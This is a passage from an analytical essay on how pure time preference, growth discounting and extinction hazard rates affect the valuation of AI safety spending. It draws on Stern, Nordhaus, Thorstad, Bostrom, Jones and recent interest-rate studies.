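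The two questions are also distinct for AI. A government could set a charge on biased hiring software by asking what rejected applicants would pay to avoid it, and the discount rate would hardly matter because everyone involved is alive. The government would still have to decide whether applicants should pay at all or the company should compensate them. Such a bargain barely makes sense for extinction, because the future people buying protection would exist only if it worked, and it is hard to say what a person would pay to exist. Deciding how much extinction matters therefore means ranking possible futures, and Nordhaus's best defence of market rates does not apply to that.

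### What specialists recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting, asking each to recommend a long-term rate, excluding project risk, and a value for each of its parts. The median recommended rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. They disagreed much more about pure time preference (δ), for which the median was 0.5%, the average 1.1% and the most common answer zero. On average, they thought the rate should rest about 62% on moral judgement and the rest on market evidence, and few would have relied on only one of the two.

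The same four researchers later compared economists with philosophers and summed up the result in their paper's title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

Agreement on a discount rate for different reasons may be good enough for climate policy, but it is less useful for AI. Two experts can both recommend 2%, one with a δ of zero and the other with a δ of 1%, and a government building sea walls can follow their shared advice. But the first expert would give a death in 100 years full weight, while the second would give it 37%. Specialists in discounting are also a small, self-selected group, and their agreement alone does not give them authority over other people's money.

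### Official rates in Washington and London

The American government has changed its discount rate several times. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) writes that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees regulation, began with a default of 10% and lowered it to 7% in 1992. In 2003 OMB issued Circular A-4, instructing agencies to use both 3% and 7%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Biden administration drafted a replacement with a default of 1.7% in April 2023 and raised the default to 2% in the final version that November.

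Cordes was one of eight outside reviewers of the draft. He agreed that 7% was too high, but thought 1.7% was falsely precise and relied too much on years when central banks had held interest rates down. He would have preferred about 3%, with 2% as a low alternative and 4% or 5% as a high one.

The Trump administration rescinded the new version in January 2025, after just over a year, and went back to the 2003 circular. It also told agencies that they would rarely need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side*. OMB (2026) published new rates for leases and cost-effectiveness studies in March, but stated that they do not apply to regulation, where the 3% and 7% rates remained in place.

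Britain has moved the other way. Its rates appear in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual officials use to appraise spending. Until 2003 the Treasury based its rate on what money could earn in the private sector. It then switched to a version of the Ramsey formula, with 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth discounting and 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports complaints that this rate "unfairly undermines" projects whose benefits come late. The Treasury asked Freeman and Groom, who both helped write the surveys, to review it.

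Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept δ at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. That gave 1.875%. After comparing this with the return on inflation-proof government bonds (slightly over 2%), a survey, and other countries' practice, they settled on 2%. They then added 1% for the risk that a typical project does badly when the economy does, which brought the total to 3%.

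The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate as part of a plan to boost investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It changed the manual on 28 October, and the headline rate is now 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

The table applies each set of rates to $1 million of damage occurring 100 years from now. It holds the American rates constant, while the British rates fall for more distant years.

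| Rule | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 circular, higher rate | 7% | $1,200 |
| United States, 2003 circular, lower rate | 3% | $52,000 |
| United States, 2023 circular | 2% | $138,000 |
| Britain before October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's advice, ordinary projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | $78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's advice, protection against disasters | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | $339,000 |

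A change of president thus cut the official value of preventing the damage by a factor of between 2.7 and 120, depending on which of the 2003 rates an agency emphasizes. The British change was smaller and came mostly from revised evidence about growth and risk. Politics still influenced it, since complaints about long-term projects prompted the review and ministers decided which recommendations to adopt.

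The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI. Freeman and Groom want a lower rate for projects whose benefits come when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparation and defence against major terrorist attacks. Work to prevent an AI disaster that would leave survivors much poorer seems to qualify, though they do not mention AI. But for effects more than 125 years away, they want officials to analyse the consequences for wellbeing directly. In a passage on the environment, they also write that methods that put a value on keeping options open handle extinction and other irreversible losses better than discounting does.

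### Who chooses for AI

An AI company decides how many of its staff will work on protecting teenagers from its chatbot and how many on controlling future models. Foundations and government agencies make similar choices. Each choice puts some weight on the future, but usually nobody writes the weight down, and outsiders can't easily work it out. Suppose a foundation pays for a project that will help ten people this year and rejects one that was expected to help 40 people in 2126. It may be discounting wellbeing by at least 1.4% a year, or it may count everyone equally and not believe the forecast. The decision is again one equation with two unknowns, the discount rate and the foundation's confidence in the forecast.

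People on each side worry, with reason, about living under the other's values. Critics from AI ethics object that a few rich donors and technologists are acting as if δ were zero without consulting anyone, and that the people who lose help as a result have no way to appeal. Longtermists object that future people have no vote, so a rate chosen by voters will reflect the impatience of the living.

Markets seem to have the weakest claim to set the discount rate. We can't infer δ from market rates, and markets give people influence in proportion to their savings, so a Kenyan data labeller with no savings has almost no say. Voters have a much stronger claim over public money, but an electorate leaves out foreigners, children and the unborn. The 2003 American circular tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States and to report effects on others separately. The 2023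 version gave agencies more scope to count effects on foreigners and encouraged them to give extra weight to people on low incomes. The White House's withdrawal of that version hurt people who would have gained from a lower discount rate, as well as many of the poor people whom advocates of present victims want to put first.

Donors spend their own money, which gives them some freedom to follow their own view of the future. Companies that build advanced AI have less justification for doing so, because when they choose how much to spend on safety, they also choose how much risk other people will run, and most of those people have no say in the decision.

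Freeman and Groom suggest that, for projects affecting several generations, officials publish the benefits year by year before any discounting, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI funder could do the same by stating how many people it expects to help this year, in 2050 and after 2100, and how confident it is in each figure. A critic who thought the funder cared too little about present or future victims could then apply a different weight and see whether the decision changed.

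## How much discounting matters if AI catastrophe could come soon

A funder that lists its expected benefits year by year has to estimate separately when an AI catastrophe might happen and how many years of later life it would destroy. Pure time preference (δ) affects both, but if the danger is close, it affects the second far more.

### The date of the catastrophe and the length of the loss

The table shows how much a unit of wellbeing counts after a delay, if a unit today counts as 1.

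| Years from now | δ = 0.1% (Stern) | δ = 1.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.0006 |

Nordhaus's δ gives a brief harm ten years from now, such as a day of severe pain, only 13% less weight than Stern's does. The two men disagree seriously only about harms several decades away.

Suppose that, without extinction, humanity would last indefinitely with the same total wellbeing every year. The discounted weights of those years add up to 1/δ, so the whole future is worth about 1,000 present years at a discount rate of 0.1% and about 67 at 1.5%. Extinction in ten years would destroy about 990 of the 1,000 at the lower rate and about 57 of the 67 at the higher rate.

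Replacing Stern's δ of 0.1% with Nordhaus's 1.5% divides the present value of the loss by about 17. The ten-year delay accounts for a factor of only 1.15, and the length of the loss accounts for a factor of 15. People who say that discounting hardly matters when the danger is close are right about the delay, but they overlook the years that would have come afterwards. About 77% of the discounted loss falls in the first century after the catastrophe at 1.5%, compared with less than 10% at 0.1%.

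Whether this changes a decision depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The next table compares two ways to spend $1 billion, measured in years of life weighted by δ. The table assumes that bednets save 250,000 people at $4,000 each, and that each person lives another 60 years. It also assumes that AI safety research removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill did. If the catastrophe happens, it comes in ten years. Otherwise, the population stays at eight billion.

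| Use of $1 billion | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 15 million | 10 million |
| AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | 79 million | 5 million |
| AI safety, if the risk is 1% | 790 million | 46 million |
| AI safety, if the risk is 10% | 7.9 billion | 460 million |

If the risk is 0.1%, the choice of δ determines whether AI safety research or bednets do more good. Above about 0.2%, the research does more good at either rate, and δ affects only how much more. If the risk is 10%, the research would need to remove only about 0.02% of that risk, instead of the assumed 1%, to match bednets even at Nordhaus's δ.

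### How likely and how soon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction from AI. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the estimate covers the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

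Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects other estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, says 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers all such numbers wild guesses and thinks the catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton agrees that the numbers are guesses and says people who give them are reporting a gut feeling.

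Some of these estimates are for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Many give no date, which matters a great deal because the annual hazard rate depends on the period covered. Ord's 10% was for a century, or about 0.1% a year, while Hubinger's 10% is for a decade, or about 1% a year.

A survey by MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. Since the list includes false information, "catastrophic harm" must cover events far short of extinction, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that humanity will end by 2030.

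Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe also vary. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might arrive as early as late 2026, or a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as Scribner notes, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

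For a funder, disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe matters much more than disagreement about its date. Even at a 1.5% discount rate, moving the catastrophe from 10 years away to 50 reduces the weight of the loss by less than half, while lowering its probability from 10% to 0.1% reduces that weight by 99%.

### When would people now alive want superintelligence?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that a high δ can be a reason for more caution about AI catastrophe, not less. He asks when developers should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the only aim is to benefit people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

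Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

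(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If the technology extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Bostrom's equations then give these best waiting times:

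| Pure time preference | Life afterwards is as good as now | Life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1.5% | 20 months | Launch at once |
| 3% | 32 months | Launch at once |

In the middle column, discounting delays the launch. Most of the 1,400 years are far away, so δ reduces their weight, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away, keep most of theirs. In the right-hand column, discounting brings the launch forward, because life after the launch is much better and an impatient person wants the improvement to start sooner. With safety improving at this pace, the effect reverses once life after the launch is about 23% better than life now.

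None of these waits makes the launch safe. After 32 months the chance of killing everyone is still about 15%.

Bostrom also finds that people who dislike gambling with their lives would wait somewhat longer before launch. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Concern for disadvantaged people therefore does not always favour slowing AI down.

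He advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, when researchers can study the actual system. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

### Häggström's objections

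The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, but Bostrom's paper appalled him. His first complaint, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper ignores future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for a later paper. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may act on it before the later paper appears.

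The omission makes a large difference. Suppose the risk is still 20% and safety improves at the same rate, but every future generation counts and nothing else threatens humanity during the wait. Each year of delay then takes one year from a very long future. Even if life before the launch counted for nothing, the best wait would be about 29 years at Stern's δ and about four and a half at Nordhaus's. Discounting therefore brings the launch forward here, although it delayed the launch for people who wanted only to extend their own lives.

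Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is right about what people want. He thinks that if you offered the average person a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, they would think you were insane. He has no survey to support this, but it seems more plausible than the idea that people would accept a 15% chance.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. This objection would stand even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still has to ask the patient.

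### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Stern's δ allows only for the chance that humanity will die out. If that chance is 1% a year instead of his 0.1%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving another century, so a benefit that arrives in 2126 loses nearly two-thirds of its expected value.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask what happens when people come to believe that the hazard is higher than they had thought. In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in any year, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the value of next year's wellbeing by

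(1 − m) × (1 − M)

because either event would stop her from enjoying it. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself multiplies it by 1 − M alone, as long as births replace deaths. Her children can enjoy what she does not live to see, but extinction would take them too.

Suppose m is 2% and M is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts at about 2.1% a year and the altruist at 0.1%. If both raise their estimate of M to 1%, the selfish person's rate rises by less than half, to about 3%, while the altruist's rises tenfold. Revising the estimated risk of extinction therefore has the largest proportional effect on the discount rates of the people who were most patient.

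Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. The danger makes people more impatient, so they invest less in the long-term future and the danger remains. Growiec and Prettner think this may help explain why governments spend so little on pandemics, climate change and AI risk.

The argument works well for a sea wall, which is a poor investment if nobody will be alive to need it, but less well for AI safety. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and anyone who funds AI safety research presumably believes that it will. Their model also leaves out safety spending, so it cannot show how much of it people would choose. The argument does give a funder who expects the danger within ten years a good reason to avoid research that will produce nothing useful until 2060.

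### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk of extinction is high and stays high, reducing it is worth much less than longtermists think. If the hazard rate never changes, humanity's expected remaining time is 1 divided by that rate. The table shows what happens if somebody permanently lowers the rate by 0.01 percentage points.

| Yearly hazard | Expected years before the cut | Expected years after the cut | Gain |
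|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 1% | 100 | 101 | 1 |

The 0.01-point cut is worth about a hundred times as much at the lower hazard, which matches Ord's estimate, as at the higher one, which matches Hubinger's. When the hazard is high, people who escape one disaster will probably soon meet another. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the cut removes a tenth of the lower hazard but only a hundredth of the higher one. But removing a tenth of the higher hazard would still add only 11 years.

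Thorstad's own model divides the future into centuries. If each century is worth v and has a chance r of ending in extinction, the expected value of the centuries to come is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, this is four times the value of one century. Removing a fraction f of the present century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds f × v whatever the risk is, so removing all of it adds only one century's worth of value. If later centuries are better than this one, the gain is larger, but a high risk then reduces it sharply.

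These gains are small only by longtermist standards. One more year for eight billion people is eight billion years of life, as much as saving 130 million people who would each live another 60 years. Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, far beyond that of relieving poverty. He accepts that some measures may be worth paying for because they benefit people alive now, so his argument doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending.

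### If the danger passes

Thorstad's result depends on the danger continuing. If humanity instead had a 10% chance of going extinct in the next ten years, and the annual risk then fell to 0.01%, survivors could expect another 10,000 years. Lowering this decade's risk by one percentage point would then add 100 years to humanity's expected survival, compared with about one year if the annual risk stayed at 1%.

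The case for spending is now stronger the more pessimistic we are about the next decade, because removing a tenth of the risk adds 100 expected years if the risk is 10% and 500 if it is 50%.

Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He agrees that it could rescue the longtermist argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the world becomes very safe afterwards. The table gives his results, in centuries of human life gained, for a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk. They assume a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

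| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, she should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

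*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons to expect that humanity will be safer later and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how this would happen fast enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but not from a hostile AI that could follow the settlers.

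Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. But this possibility matters most for an AI budget. Some risks come with a transition and need not recur. If the first AI systems more capable than people share human aims, they may be able to detect and stop hostile systems that come later. Superintelligence may also prove impossible to build, in which case it never posed a danger.

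Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since they are still dangerous 80 years after their invention. Every new AI model could pose another risk, and as computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to build one. A system powerful enough to protect everyone would be a serious threat if its aims changed or the wrong people controlled it.

Past experience can't settle the question. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so the natural hazard must be low, but this is little evidence about dangers people created only recently. But a funder does not have to be sure. If there is a 10% chance that the danger will pass as in the example above, and a 90% chance that the hazard will stay at 1% a year, lowering this decade's risk by one percentage point adds about 11 years on average, mostly from the 10% case.

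### Uncertainty about the rate itself

Climate economists had found the same pattern in discount rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) shows that a planner who does not know what the right rate will be should average the weights that the possible rates give to the future, rather than the rates themselves. A high rate soon reduces its weight to almost nothing, so after a few centuries nearly all of the average comes from the lowest rate.

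Suppose a planner thinks that Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5% are equally likely to be right.

| Years from now | Average weight | Single rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.77% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.57% |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.17% |

The discount rate starts near the simple average of 0.8% and falls towards 0.1%. The uncertainty makes almost no difference for a brief harm ten years away, but a large one for extinction. A planner who used 0.8% throughout would value the whole future at 125 present years, whereas averaging the totals under the two possible rates, 1,000 and 67, gives about 533. If she gave Stern's 0.1% only a 10% chance of being right, the average would still be 160.

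Uncertainty about the hazard rate weakens Thorstad's objection in the same way. Someone who is 90% sure that the hazard is 1% a year, but sees a 10% chance that it is 0.1%, should expect a permanent cut of 0.01 percentage points to add about 12 years, rather than the one year they would expect if they were certain of 1%.

Weitzman's result concerns uncertainty about the return on investment, and it requires that uncertainty to persist, because rates that alternated between high and low would average out over a century. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) measures the effect using two centuries of American interest rates and finds that persistent uncertainty justifies lower rates for the distant future. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) describe how Britain and France adopted official rates that decline over time, an approach they trace to Weitzman.

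The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that if a planner averages an investment's future value instead of its present value, the result reverses and the long-run discount rate rises towards the highest candidate rate. Most economists who have worked on the puzzle since then have sided with Weitzman, though for different reasons.

Applying the result to δ, the rate of pure time preference, is a further step, because δ is a moral judgement and no future event will reveal which value was correct. Stern would not have accepted a compromise rate just because Nordhaus disagreed with him. Weitzman took this step in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* and found that even a minute probability that δ is close to zero can push the expected damage from warming towards infinity, a result he called disturbing. A lasting risk of extinction keeps the expected damage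 finite. If that risk is 0.1% every year, the whole future is worth no more than about 1,000 present years, even to someone who sets δ at zero.

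## Whether a richer future is a reason to spend less now

Most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus came from growth discounting (ηg), which gives even someone who rejects pure time preference a reason to put off spending. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, that reason becomes much stronger when the spending would prevent losses of money, but not when it would prevent losses of life.

### Nordhaus's ramp

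Nordhaus's policy ramp, which starts with a low carbon price and moves to a much higher one later, relies on the return to capital. At 5.5% a year, $1 billion becomes about $14.5 billion in 50 years. A government that puts most of its money into factories, schools and research today can buy far more emissions cuts later, when people can also afford them more easily. Until then, it should make only the cuts that do more good than ordinary investment would.

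The argument for spending less now fails if the expected growth doesn't come. DICE subtracts climate damage from each year's output but assumes that warming doesn't affect technological progress. If warming also slows progress, future people will be poorer than the planner assumed, and she will have discounted their losses too heavily. With Nordhaus's δ and η, lowering growth from 2% to 1% reduces the discount rate from 5.5% to 3.5%. The present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years then rises from $4,700 to $32,000.

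Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson raised a different problem in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). Growth produces more phones and cars but not more coral reefs, and as reefs become relatively scarce, people will give up more of other things to keep one. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, the number of reefs stays the same, and phones are such a poor substitute for reefs that the amount people would pay to save one rises twice as fast as consumption, by about 4% a year. A reef worth $1 million today would be worth about $52 million in 100 years, and the present value of losing it then would be $248,000 at Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate. Stern's 1.4% gives almost the same present value for a loss in 100 years that stays at $1 million. When Sterner and Persson added rising relative prices to a version of DICE, they found that this could justify as much extra emissions cutting as a low discount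 rate.

### Growth discounting at the speed of AI

With an η of 2 and growth of 10% a year, growth alone adds 20 percentage points to the annual discount rate. A dollar lost in ten years then counts for about 16 cents today (15 by the exact calculation), compared with 68 cents if growth is 2%. If AI-assisted fraud will cost pensioners $1 billion in 2036, a planner who expects 10% growth should pay no more than about $160 million now to prevent it, because the average person would by then be 2.6 times as rich and would miss each stolen dollar much less.

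Nobody knows whether growth will reach 10%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. A planner who thinks 2% and 10% growth equally likely should average the weights that the two rates imply for a future dollar, as Weitzman advised for uncertain discount rates. A dollar in ten years then counts for 42 cents.

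None of this applies to someone who dies, because the dead do not get richer. People also pay more to stay alive as their incomes rise. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v. For the average American v is about 6, since consumption is around $40,000 a year and a year of life is worth roughly $240,000. When η is 2, his formula becomes

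v = 7c − 1

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Ten years of 10% growth raise c to 2.6 and v to about 17, so a year of life in 2036 is worth nearly $1.8 million. Growth discounting then divides this by 6.7, leaving about $265,000. Before any pure time preference, a year of life in 2036 therefore counts for 10% more than a year of life now, while a dollar in 2036 has lost about 85% of its weight.

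Growth discounting gives less weight to future losses of money, such as stolen savings or missed salaries, whichever kind of AI harm causes them. This applies only if the victims share in the growth. Deaths keep their full weight, whether a chatbot's advice kills a teenager in 2036 or an AI catastrophe kills people that year.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones wrote the paper, which a journal published in 2024, to ask when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. He imagines that society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. Each year of running it raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance p of killing everyone. (Jones writes p as δ and η as γ.) Another year is worthwhile as long as

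g > p × v

The left side is the gain, measured as a share of a year's consumption. The right side is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the life it would end, expressed in the same units. Pure time preference cancels out because the extra consumption and the loss of life would both last for the whole future.

With g at 10% and p at 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η.

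| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If p is 2% instead, the risk is too high whenever v exceeds 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on, whatever η is. Jones says he made up both values of p, and how much the result changes between them is a reason not to take any row of the table as advice.

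An η of 1 and an η of 2 give very different results because any η above 1 limits how much wellbeing wealth can provide. When η is 2, the average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of wellbeing, so even infinite wealth could raise their wellbeing by only a sixth.

Poorer people are further from the ceiling and have more to gain. With an η of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. At a p of 2%, she would run the AI for about five years, while the average American would not run it at all. In this model, poor people therefore lose more than rich people if AI is held back, provided that the poor get their share of the growth.

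Jones also considers a single, permanent decision to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| η | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
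| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make a large difference because years of life, unlike dollars, don't lose value as people get more of them. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With the discounting Jones uses, this makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer.

A planner who cares more about the distant future may accept either less or more risk from AI. When Jones puts more weight on later years, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at an η of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts every additional person as a gain. In another example, with a fixed number of births each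 year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

These figures are too high to use as a guide to policy. They come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, and from assuming that medicine would never lengthen lives by other means. Jones notes that his models leave out safety research and delay. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* corrects another omission in the first model, which assumes that the economy stops growing once the AI is turned off. If the economy can still grow by 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and to zero in another.

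### People whose incomes fall

Growth discounting normally uses average growth, which hides people whose incomes fall. Suppose a translator earning $50,000 loses her job to software and finds another that pays $25,000, so her g is negative. At an η of 2, an extra dollar now does her four times as much good as it did before, and about 25 times as much good as it would do the average person after ten years of 10% growth.

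A few people like her can change the discount rate for a whole group. In a group of ten workers who each earn $50,000, average income might grow by 10% a year to $130,000 after ten years, with one worker earning $25,000 and the other nine about $141,000. If the planner uses average growth, a dollar shared equally among the ten at that point counts for 15 cents. If the planner works out the weight for each person, it counts for 51 cents, mostly because of the worker whose income fell. The growth discount rate drops from about 20% a year to about 7%.

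The same η limits how far gains can make up for losses. Halving one worker's income lowers her wellbeing by as much as another worker on the same salary would gain by becoming infinitely rich. If AI halved as many incomes as it raised, total wellbeing would fall, however rich the winners became. In the example there are nine winners for each loser, and together they gain nearly six times as much wellbeing as she loses. They could also restore her old salary with 2% of their income.

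Whether they would do so is a political question. Karger and colleagues report that experts strongly favour targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A planner who discounts the translator's losses at the average rate implicitly assumes that somebody has already compensated her.

### What interest rates can show

If investors expected AI to make people rich soon, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and would rather borrow, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). With a δ of 1% and an η of 1, increasing growth from 1% to 30% a year raises the real rate from 2% to 31%. Expecting extinction has a similar effect, because people have no reason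 to save for years they don't expect to live through.

Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, they also found that long-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly wrong. By "transformative" they mean a change as large as the industrial revolution.

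In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but far below what it would be if investors confidently expected growth of 30%, or even 10%. He added that an expected rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

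The test is much less useful for extinction. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds roughly one point to the interest rate, so even if every investor accepted Hubinger's 10% chance within a decade, the rate would rise by only about one point. Ord's 10% over a century would add a tenth of a point. Interest rates often move by that much for other reasons. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction also sees a 90% chance of having to repay her debts, which limits how recklessly she will spend.

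Estimates of the neutral real rate (the short-term rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed) have risen by roughly one percentage point in the United States since 2020. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that the four estimates they use fell in the days around major AI releases, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

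Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found the same pattern in American government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. So good news about AI progress coincided with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release either made investors expect growth to be about 0.05 percentage points a year slower, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points.

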